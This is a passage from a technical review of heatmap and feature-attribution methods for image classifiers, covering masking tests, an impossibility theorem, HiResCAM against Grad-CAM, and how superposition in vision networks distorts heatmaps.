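The wins are not fully independent, because all the runs used the same three networks, some with only a different random seed or altered settings. Sakib and colleagues also did no formal significance tests. The test favours masking, because the masking map is made by hiding parts of the image and measuring the fall in the same score that the test uses. Adding this map to the gradient map should therefore improve the result.

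The ranking looks very different on an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores the top 20 percent of the object's pixels. Higher is better:

| Method | SBD | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Gradient map | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Masking map | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Combined map | 0.114 | 0.074 |

The masking map, which was best at deletion, comes last at insertion. The combined map beats the gradient map on Pascal VOC but scores only half as much on SBD, although both gradient methods' SBD scores varied widely between runs. Sakib and colleagues say insertion favours broad maps and don't use it to choose the best method. They may be right, but a method that does better on one masking test and worse on another is not clearly more faithful.

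To measure leakage, they hid the highest-scoring 20 percent of pixels outside the object and counted any large change in the region's score against the map. The combined map did better than the gradient map on both collections, and the masking map did best. But this measure can penalise a faithful explanation, for example if the network recognises boats partly by the water around them. The measure also uses only how the map ranks the pixels, so it hides a fifth of the background even if the map puts almost no heat there.

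The gradient map's leakage score on Pascal VOC suggests a further problem. It averaged 0.982, mainly because the score with DeepLabV3 was about 2.57, compared with 0.27 for FCN and 0.12 for LRASPP. A probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so values above 1 must come from images where hiding the background more than doubled the region's probability. This is most likely when the network barely detected the object to begin with, because even a small rise is then relatively large. Hand-drawn outlines allow such cases, since the mask covers the object whether or not the network found it.

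The gradient map was the most stable of the four. Sakib and colleagues changed each image slightly, for example by adding noise, blurring it or flipping it, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The gradient map had an average correlation of 0.978 on both collections. The combined map was less stable than the gradient map but more stable than the masking map.

The combined map also takes much longer to compute than the gradient map, although Sakib and colleagues give no times. If the grid size of 14 means 14 squares on each side, the method runs the network 196 more times for every explanation. The fixed squares also cause errors. In some of the published failures, the map misses thin parts of an object because they fill only a small part of any square. In others, textured background that often appears with the object stays somewhat highlighted because masking reinforces it.

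## What no processing of a finished heatmap can add

RefineCAM and Dual-Evidence Attribution both get more evidence from the model. Post-processing, such as thresholding a finished heatmap or tracing its peaks with SAM, does not. If two models produce the same heatmap for an image, post-processing will give both the same refined heatmap, however good the technique, so the refined heatmap can't show which model made the decision.

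### Three models with the same heatmap

Take an image of two pixels, both with brightness 1, and three invented models:

$$F_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad F_B = 3x_1 - 2x_1^2 + x_2, \qquad F_C = 2x_1 - x_1^2 + x_2$$

The two pixels act separately in each model, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score equal to the change in its own part of the formula as its brightness goes from 0 to 1. For the first pixel, that score is 1 in model A, 3 − 2 = 1 in model B and 2 − 1 = 1 in model C. The second pixel also scores 1 in all three models.

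| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum over both pixels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope of the output in $x_1$ at the image | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Output with $x_1 = 0.9$ | 1.9 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Output with $x_1 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Slightly brightening the first pixel raises the output of model A, lowers the output of model B and leaves that of model C almost unchanged. A person who has only the heatmap can't tell which of these will happen.

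Write $H(F,x)$ for the heatmap of model $F$ on image $x$, and $R$ for any refinement that uses only the heatmap and the image. Then

$$H(F,x) = H(G,x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R\big(H(F,x),x\big) = R\big(H(G,x),x\big)$$

This holds whether $R$ is a simple threshold or a network trained on a billion masks. SAM can add facts about the picture, such as where the dog ends, but those facts are the same for both models. If $R$ uses random numbers, the two refined maps may differ by chance, but that difference carries no information about the models. The general principle is the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) describes a version in which adding noise to an experiment's result can never reduce the risk of a bad decision for someone who already makes the best use of that result.

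Models like these three are easy to construct, because Integrated Gradients is linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define this property for a heatmap method $\phi$ as

$$\phi(x, f + \lambda g) = \phi(x, f) + \lambda\,\phi(x, g)$$

The function $x_1 - x_1^2$ is zero at both the black baseline and the image, so its heatmap is blank, but its slope at the image is −1. Adding it once to model A gives model C, and adding it twice gives model B. A similar term for one pixel could be added to the class score of a real photograph classifier. The output and heatmap for a given photograph would stay the same, but the score's response to a small change in that pixel could take any value.

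A refinement that queries the model again can overcome this limit, but only if it tests inputs on which the models' outputs differ. All three models output 1 when the first pixel is blacked out, so a masking test that fills with black would not distinguish them, but setting the pixel to 0.9 does.

A score of zero doesn't guarantee that removing an input would have no effect. In the earlier example, a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3, receives the scores (1, 0). A model that outputs its first input receives the same scores. Lowering the second input from 3 to 2.9 changes neither model's output, but setting it to 0 lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second model's at 1.

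Another kind of heatmap might also distinguish the models. The plain gradient is (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) for models A, B and C. But it is (1, 1) for both $x_1 + x_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + x_2$, although blacking out the first pixel lowers the first output by 1 and the second by 0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

A heatmap is only a summary, so some different models will share one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, for a whole family of methods, there are always two models that share a heatmap but differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

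The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the baseline can be several images, with the model's outputs on them averaged. The linearity condition is narrower than Taimeskhanov and Garreau's. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a pixel's score may depend only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not, but the simpler argument about identical maps still applies to them.

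Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a heatmap as a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output responds when pixel $j$ changes by at most $\delta$, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which the first answer is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which the second is true. The user looks at the heatmap $\Phi(f)$ and chooses the second answer with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. Two numbers describe how well this works:

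$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model in the first set, and sensitivity is the same for the second set. Someone who ignores the heatmap and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. Someone who always chooses the first answer gets 1 and 0. Any rule that ignores the heatmap gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that rules that use it can't guarantee more:

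$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the pixel can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside that small range. A black pixel with a black baseline violates this assumption, but its Integrated Gradients score is always zero. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in the specified way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this exactly.

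The proof constructs the two models for a pixel with brightness 1, a baseline of 0, and a question about brightness changes of up to 0.1. As the brightness rises from 0.9 to 1, the first model's output rises from 0.9 to 1 and the second's falls from 1.1 to 1. Below 0.9, each model's output follows a straight line that reaches 0 at the baseline, with a slope of 1 for the first model and about 1.22 for the second. Completeness makes the pixel's score equal to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline, so the score is 1 in both models. The user therefore sees the same heatmap and chooses the second answer with the same probability $h$ in both cases. Specificity can be at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum can't exceed 1.

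The builder can set the free slope to produce any score, so two models that behave identically near the image can receive completely different scores for it.

### From one pixel to a region

The question in the theorem is about a single pixel, but the user may consult the whole heatmap to answer it. In the published proof, the other pixels have no effect and the chosen score is zero, so both models produce a blank map and every region sum is also zero. Summing scores within segments, as XRAI does, can't help answer a question about one pixel if the complete list of scores can't.

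People who use segments usually want to know about a whole region. In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to any group of pixels whose effects add up near the image. For example, the region sum is 2 for models A, B and C, but if both pixels become slightly brighter by the same amount, the output of A rises at a rate of 2, that of C rises at a rate of 1, and that of B stays level to first order.

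The extension assumes models with up to $2^k$ straight pieces for a group of $k$ pixels, which is more than a million for 20 pixels. The model in the proof is a sum of one-pixel functions, so a ReLU network can represent it with only a few units per pixel if the behaviour in question is itself made of straight pieces. The condition that effects add up is more restrictive than the number of pieces. A network that detects the outline of an ear responds to combinations of pixels, and the proof doesn't cover questions about combinations.

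The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of hiding a region, because hidden pixels take baseline values, which lie outside the small range around the image. A region's sum can still equal this effect exactly, as in models A, B and C, where the sum of 2 equals the drop in output when both pixels turn black. The sum is also exact for any region whose pixels don't interact with the rest of the image. If they do interact, the sum can be wrong, as it was for the second input of the model that outputs the smaller value. A user can't tell from the heatmap which case applies.

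### Experiments on eight datasets

Trained networks might be easier to interpret than the worst cases in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and examined a sample of ten pixels.

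One task was to predict from a feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to predict from the size of the score, ignoring its sign, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for each task. To find the true answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

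SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on simple tables are also simple, so a gradient still describes their behavior well a little further from the example.

The image results have less bearing on ordinary heatmaps than they seem to. Few people use a heatmap to learn how making one pixel slightly brighter would affect the output, and a single pixel usually has a tiny effect. When the researchers tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change at all. Scores could be useless for individual pixels and still rank whole regions sensibly, as several methods do on masking tests, but the experiment did not test regions.

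### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs that answer it. They prove that this works for the question of whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The user tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and concludes that the model is sensitive if any output rises above its normal level, here set to zero. Suppose a sensitive model's output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, and that it can't change faster than $L$ per unit. The test then never gives a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability

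$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The output must stay above zero for some distance on either side of its peak, so a random value can land within that range. With several pixels, all the values must land in range in the same run, so the single-pixel fraction is raised to the power of the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Detecting 90 percent of sensitive models then takes about 22,000 runs.

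Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the peak lies well inside the range. If the peak lies at the edge of the range for all ten pixels, only half of each interval is available, and the number of runs rises by a factor of $2^{10}$, to more than 22 million. Such a search is infeasible for a segment of a thousand pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other method of choosing the inputs can do much better in the worst case.

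A more specific question takes much less work to answer. To learn whether a classifier still predicts a tumour after the cross is removed from an X-ray, a tester needs to run it only once, on the edited image. The result depends on how the editor fills the gap, but it answers the question directly, whereas a heatmap may not.

### Useful advice and stable maps

Some limits remain even for methods with full access to the model. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider people who want to change a model's decision about them. A heatmap provides recourse if changing the input in the direction it indicates would change the decision within the distance the person can manage. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes its scores jump. For some continuous models, no method can produce heatmaps that always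 have both properties.

A model with the output $x^2$ shows this. Suppose a user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Above $x = 0.25$ only a move to the right works, so the score must be positive. Below −0.25 only a move to the left works, so the score must be negative. A continuous score must pass through zero in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, although a move of 1 either way would succeed.

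Fokkema and colleagues show the same thing with an automatic check on profile pictures. The check accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same very small negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Making the whole picture lighter or darker doesn't change that difference, so none of these maps helps someone get the picture accepted, even though darkening the background alone could.

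This theorem also applies to refined maps, because a heatmap method followed by a refinement still gives each pixel a score. The conflict it describes arises only near inputs where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input that meets its assumptions. Fokkema and colleagues suggest showing several possible directions, but a refinement that produces a single clean map shows only one.

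### Are such models rare?

Training may never produce the awkward models used to prove these theorems, so a rule for reading heatmaps could fail the worst-case standard and still be right for 99 of 100 real classifiers.

The models in the proofs are simple, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. They take models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. The slope there is $na - 1$, which is positive whenever $a$ exceeds $1/n$, and so whenever $a$ exceeds 0.5. For the baselines they consider, the score is positive only if $a$ exceeds 2 or some higher value. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29 percent of the time. Anyone who takes a positive score to mean that raising the input raises the output,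 and a negative score to mean the reverse, would be wrong at least that often.

These are invented models, and results from trained ones are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for a model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the measured links between scores and effects were not significant after statistical correction, and agreement between attribution methods did not indicate whether they agreed with the real effects. Although the scores failed to locate deletions, they recovered an inserted sentiment signal well above chance, so heatmaps of trained models can evidently contain useful information for some questions. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee.

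### What extra assumptions can restore

Prior knowledge about the model can also rule out cases like B and C. Suppose a user knew that the slope in $x_1$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of brightness. The score of 1 is the average slope between black and the image, so the slope at the image must lie between $1 - \beta/2$ and $1 + \beta/2$. If $\beta$ is below 2, the slope at the image must be positive. Knowing that $\beta$ is below 2 would therefore exclude model B, where $\beta$ is 4, and model C, where it is exactly 2.

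Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a general theory for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. They then ask whether the explanation narrows the range of predictions that the remaining models could make on other inputs. If it doesn't, the explanation is uninformative, however accurate it is. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but become informative if the size of the slope and its rate of change are limited. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when their depth is limited.

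Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the unrestricted models, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. This is a warning for people who average SHAP scores over a dataset and drop features with a low average, a practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes as typical. Günther and colleagues also reject the idea that better presentation can restore missing information. Their position is the closest published statement of the argument about identical maps.

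Their standard is strict because it counts only what the user can exclude with certainty and ignores evidence that merely makes some models less likely. It is also lenient, because an explanation can pass by excluding possibilities only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. They therefore call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient.

For photograph classifiers, suitable assumptions are hard to justify. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model is smooth and nearly linear, every complete and linear method gives almost the same scores as the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, provided the method gives zero to inputs the model ignores and does not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The difference is at most $LdM/2$, where $L$ measures how strongly the method reacts to such changes, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $M$ measures how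 strongly the model curves. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the bound is useful only if the curvature is extremely small, which is not guaranteed for ordinary networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers at least state the assumptions behind their scores, and offers a ten-item checklist for doing so.

A more ambitious response is to build the model so that the explanation is part of its computation. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) adds up predictions that a network makes from different groups of image patches. The paper proves that groups are necessary when inputs interact. Suppose the correct output is $x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. Showing either input alone gives 0, and showing both gives 1. Separate scores for the two inputs would each have to be 0, so they couldn't add up to 1, but a single score for the pair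 can match all three results.

Adding up a finished heatmap's scores within a segment doesn't show whether the model used the inputs jointly or independently. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1x_2$ the scores (0.5, 0.5), which correctly total 1, but it gives the same scores to $(x_1+x_2)/2$, where each input contributes independently. *Sum-of-Parts* avoids this ambiguity about how groups are combined because the model itself uses the groups. However, this explains a new model, and the network that produces each group's prediction remains as hard to understand as before.

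### Making a heatmap easier to read

Post-processing may still help people, because they can't extract everything that a heatmap contains. A 224-by-224-pixel map holds 50,176 scores, and a ranking of 20 regions may convey more to a person even though it contains less information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans even though only someone with enough computing power can read them. Decrypting it can "create usable information" for everyone else. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that transforming data adds no information but can make existing information easier to use.

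Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this distinction to decisions such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the image and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. Any benefit must come from helping real people notice or use something they would otherwise miss. Guo and colleagues ask whether the patient is ill, not how the model works, but the same reasoning applies to a refined heatmap. It might teach an ordinary reader something new about the model, but not an ideal one.

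Experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary readers benefit. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. That result covers many kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that region maps fail, but developers can't assume a clearer map will help. To find out, they would have to give one group the raw maps and another the refined maps, ask both a question about the model whose answer is known, and compare how often each group gets it right.

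## What entangled internal features do to a heatmap

A network often mixes several features in the same channels, which can cause two problems in a heatmap before any refinement begins. The heatmap may highlight a region that had no effect on the output, which a better attribution method can correct. It may also highlight the right region without showing which of the mixed features mattered there. Segmentation corrects neither problem, and can make a wrongly highlighted region look more convincing.

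### More features than channels

At each position in a layer's grid, the channel values form a list, the activation vector $h$. Researchers often treat a feature, such as fur, as a direction in the space of these vectors. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its strength. With two channels, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. If the network stores a third feature, some of the directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up part of another.

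*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can still recover all the features' values to within a chosen tolerance. The interesting case is a layer with more recoverable features than dimensions.

This is possible when features are rare. Suppose a network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in 5 percent of cases, they cancel out in only 0.25 percent.

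A channel that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition can produce such channels, but it isn't the only cause. If a network stores fur and wheels at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the channel axes, both channels respond to both features, though a linear readout can still separate them perfectly. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that develop polysemantic units even though they have enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

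The Welch bound gives the least overlap that crowding forces on a layer. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$,

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

This follows from the $d$ by $d$ table of overlaps $w_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $d^2/m$. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes $d$ to that sum, which leaves at least $d(d-m)/m$ for the squares of the other $d(d-1)$ entries. The largest of these squares is at least their average.

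For three directions in two dimensions, the squares of the six off-diagonal entries sum to at least 1.5, so some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees reach this minimum exactly. *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014) credits Rankin with the bound for real vectors and Welch with the bound for complex vectors.

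The bound is much lower in wide layers. For 5,000 directions in 512 channels it is about 0.04, so crowding alone doesn't force any two features to overlap strongly. Small overlaps can still add up when many features are present at once.

### A wheel that has no effect

Take a layer with two channels in which fur has the direction $u = (1, 0)$ and wheel has the direction $v = (0.5, 0.866)$. They are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. An invented picture has two positions, one containing fur and the other a wheel, both at full strength. The network scores the picture for fur:

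$$S = \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot h_p - 0.6)$$

The fur adds $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The wheel registers as 0.5 in the fur direction, which is below the threshold, so it adds nothing. Removing the wheel leaves the score at 0.4, while removing the fur reduces it to 0. The threshold suppresses the overlap but also weakens the signal from real fur.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over both positions before multiplying it by the activations. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the fur and $(0, 0)$ at the wheel, so the average is $(0.5, 0)$.

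| | Fur | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.866) |
| Contribution to the score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM heat | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Heat from position-wise gradients | 1 | 0 |

The wheel gets half as much heat as the fur. A refinement that keeps everything above 40 percent of the maximum and prompts SAM with the remaining peaks would draw a crisp outline around the wheel, even though the wheel has no effect. Because the outline would trace the wheel accurately, the mistake would be harder to suspect.

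Both the overlap and the averaging contribute to this error. If the wheel's direction were $(0, 1)$, the averaged gradient would give the wheel no heat. Averaging can also misplace heat without any overlap, as in the earlier example of two birds, where the same feature appears twice but only one appearance matters.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then sums over the channels, as Hasany and colleagues later did for segmentation networks. The fur now gets a heat of 1 and the wheel gets 0, so a better attribution puts the heat in the right place. The fur's heat is still larger than its contribution of 0.4, because the gradient does not reflect the 0.6 that the network subtracts. Saturation also remains a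 problem, because a feature whose gradient has fallen to zero gets no heat.

### Where HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer, provided the user applies it to the last convolutional layer. In such a network the class score is

$$S = \sum_p\sum_k w^k_p A^k_p + b$$

The gradient at each position is the weight $w^k_p$. The heat at a position is therefore exactly how much it adds to the score, and the whole map adds up to $S - b$. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers at the end, or the fur-and-wheel network, which applies a threshold at each position.

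Many common networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each channel over all positions just before the final layer. Every position in a channel then has the same weight, so averaging the gradient changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of these networks, and the wheel error can't arise there.

In these networks, overlap can instead make a correct heatmap misleading. If the fur score had no threshold, it would be $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and removing the wheel would lower it to 1. Heat on the wheel would then be correct, because the wheel raises the score. But a person looking at the map might conclude that the network uses wheels as evidence, when the wheel has only produced the same signal as faint fur.

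To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM's average intersection over union with hand-drawn outlines from Pascal VOC was 31.8 percent on the ResNet, and HiResCAM's was 29.1 percent. On the DenseNet, the figures were 29.4 and 28.9 percent. They also showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger 71 percent of the time and the HiResCAM highlight bigger 14 percent of the time.

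The less accurate explanation of the computation therefore looked better to people and matched objects more closely. Like Petsiuk and colleagues, Draelos and Carin warn against judging an explanation by its overlap with an object. They also measure the distance between each map and the locations the network used, and report zero for HiResCAM in every class. This result isn't evidence beyond their proof, because they use the proof to define those locations.

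The difference can matter in medicine. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and the body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, independently applied the same correction to networks that outline objects. For pixels a network had labelled "car", maps from averaged gradients also highlighted sky, trees and street, while maps from position-wise gradients highlighted only areas related to the car. They found similar differences for teeth and kidney tumours. Their evidence is a set of example images, and they favour the new maps partly because the heat lies close to the outlined object, which indicates plausibility rather than faithfulness.

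### The right place and an unknown feature

Position-wise gradients don't separate features that share a channel. Suppose a channel responds equally to fur and wheels, has a weight of 1 in the class score, and has an activation of 0.8 at some position. Several different contents could have produced that value:

| What is at the position | Activation | Heat | Activation after removing the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
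| Fur at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wheel at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fur at 0.4 and wheel at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The heat is the same in every row, although removing the wheel could have no effect, halve the activation or reduce it to zero. Other channels may contain enough information to tell these cases apart, but the heatmap has already added the channels into one number for each position. No processing of the finished heatmap, including sharpening its borders, can undo that sum. Smaller segments won't help either if the fur and the wheel belong to a toy dog that fits inside one cell of the grid.

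The fur-and-wheel network has the same problem when both features share a position. The activation is then $(1.5, 0.866)$ and the score is 0.9. The wheel now adds 0.5 to the score, although it added nothing on its own. HiResCAM gives the position a heat of 1.5 but can't show that a third of that heat comes from the wheel.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues found something similar in the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024). They studied a unit that appears to detect curves, and split the gradient times the activation at each position into its positive and negative parts. In some images, evidence for and against a curve came from different places, which made the map easy to read. In others, a single position strongly excited the unit through some channels and strongly inhibited it through others. A heatmap then marks the same spot for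 both effects, without showing what there excites the unit and what inhibits it.

Even a heatmap that highlights the correct location can suggest the wrong explanation. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They found that classifiers built on it use "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the target object. A heatmap that faithfully reflected such a feature would highlight the background. A user might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background instead of the object, and segmentation would give the highlighted region a neat border without correcting that mistake.

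### Toy networks with too few hidden units

Hamblin and colleagues used networks small enough that the researchers could know which inputs should matter. Each network received six numbers and had to return their absolute values. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network can do this exactly with two hidden units per input, or twelve in total. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units on inputs that were mostly zeros.

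They then switched on one input at a time, with a value of 1 or −1, and measured how much positive and negative attribution passed through the hidden layer to each output. With 12 hidden units, each input had positive attribution to its own output and none to the others. As the hidden layer shrank, inputs also gained positive and negative attribution to outputs they should not affect. The networks still performed well, because positive attribution exceeded negative only for the correct output.

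This is good evidence that crowding can create misleading attributions, since the correct answer is known and the width of the hidden layer is what changed. But crowding affects some heatmaps more than others. For the unrelated outputs, the positive and negative parts add up to zero or less, so a map that adds the channels and then drops negative values would show nothing. The misleading evidence appears when a method displays the two parts separately or takes absolute values before adding. More detailed explanations can therefore be more vulnerable to entanglement than coarse ones.

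Evidence can cancel because the computation requires it, not only because features are crowded. Hamblin and colleagues also trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, even a network with enough hidden units has to cancel the positive evidence that at least one is on with negative evidence that both are. A smaller network adds spurious cancellations between unrelated inputs. Researchers can tell the useful cancellations from the spurious ones in a toy network, but nobody knows in advance how a full-sized classifier should compute a feature.

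For InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues therefore used an indirect test. If features interfere, an image that contains a strongly interfering feature should produce large attributions in many units. They took 20 random units from each layer and listed the images with the largest attributions for each unit. For each layer, they divided the number of distinct images by the total number of entries in the 20 lists. This measure is 1 if the units share no images and 1/20 if all the lists are the same.

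The measure fell substantially in deeper layers, as superposition predicts. For images chosen by how strongly each unit responded, it stayed close to 1 throughout. The result fits superposition but doesn't prove it, because an image crowded with objects might produce large attributions in many units for other reasons.

### Shared neurons in a vision-language model

Some vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, are bad at matching properties to objects. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for the cause in CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used model that measures how well an image fits a caption. They made 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes and recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons in the model's image encoder. For each neuron, they identified which of 16 properties appeared most often in the 30 pictures that activated it most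 strongly.

Some neurons responded to several features. Neuron 563 in the 16th block responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink, and its activation was low for a picture of only a triangle. If a heatmap for a caption relied on this neuron, the heat at a pink square would not show whether the colour or the shape had produced it.

The researchers go too far in calling this proof of superposition. They show that neurons respond to several properties, but a rotation of perfectly separate features would have the same effect. Looking at a neuron's top examples is also a weak test. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model in which people found a pattern in the top examples for 80 percent of real neurons and 82 percent of random directions.

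The researchers also made Grad-CAM maps for a picture of a red square and a green circle. For the caption "a green circle", the heat was on the circle. For "a green square", which the picture did not contain, the heat was split between the two shapes. They interpret this as a failure to bind colour to shape. That may be right, but Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so it could also have spread heat to a shape that had little effect on the model's output. Position-wise maps would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers report none.

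Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then looked for a link between shared neurons and the model's mistakes. For each pair of properties, they calculated a superposition score from 1,000 neurons. Pairs with higher scores tended to have image representations that were closer together and easier to confuse, but the researchers describe the correlation as weak and say that it needs further study.

A more serious problem is that the score adds up each neuron's preference for either property. A neuron that responds only to red counts as much towards the pair "red and square" as one that responds equally to both. The score can therefore be high even if the two properties share no neurons, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether sharing causes the errors.

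Location is also less certain in transformers like CLIP, because their attention layers move information between positions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suggest that this is why some of their activation maps don't line up well with the shapes. Even an exact account of which grid positions mattered would then not show exactly which parts of the photograph mattered.

### Evidence from large vision models

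No one has directly measured how much superposition a large vision model contains. A researcher would need to choose a list of features, a decoder and an error tolerance, then count how many of the features the decoder recovers from one layer within that tolerance. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained language or vision network in their survey. They consider it an open question whether superposition describes trained networks or is only a useful way to think about them.

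A study described by Shi and colleagues provides indirect evidence. Researchers narrowed the layer before the classifier in small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks with small, deliberate changes to the images. The narrower the layer, the more closely the pattern of the attacks followed the overlaps between the classes' directions. This is consistent with harmful interference, but the features were the classes themselves, not intermediate properties the network detects, such as fur.

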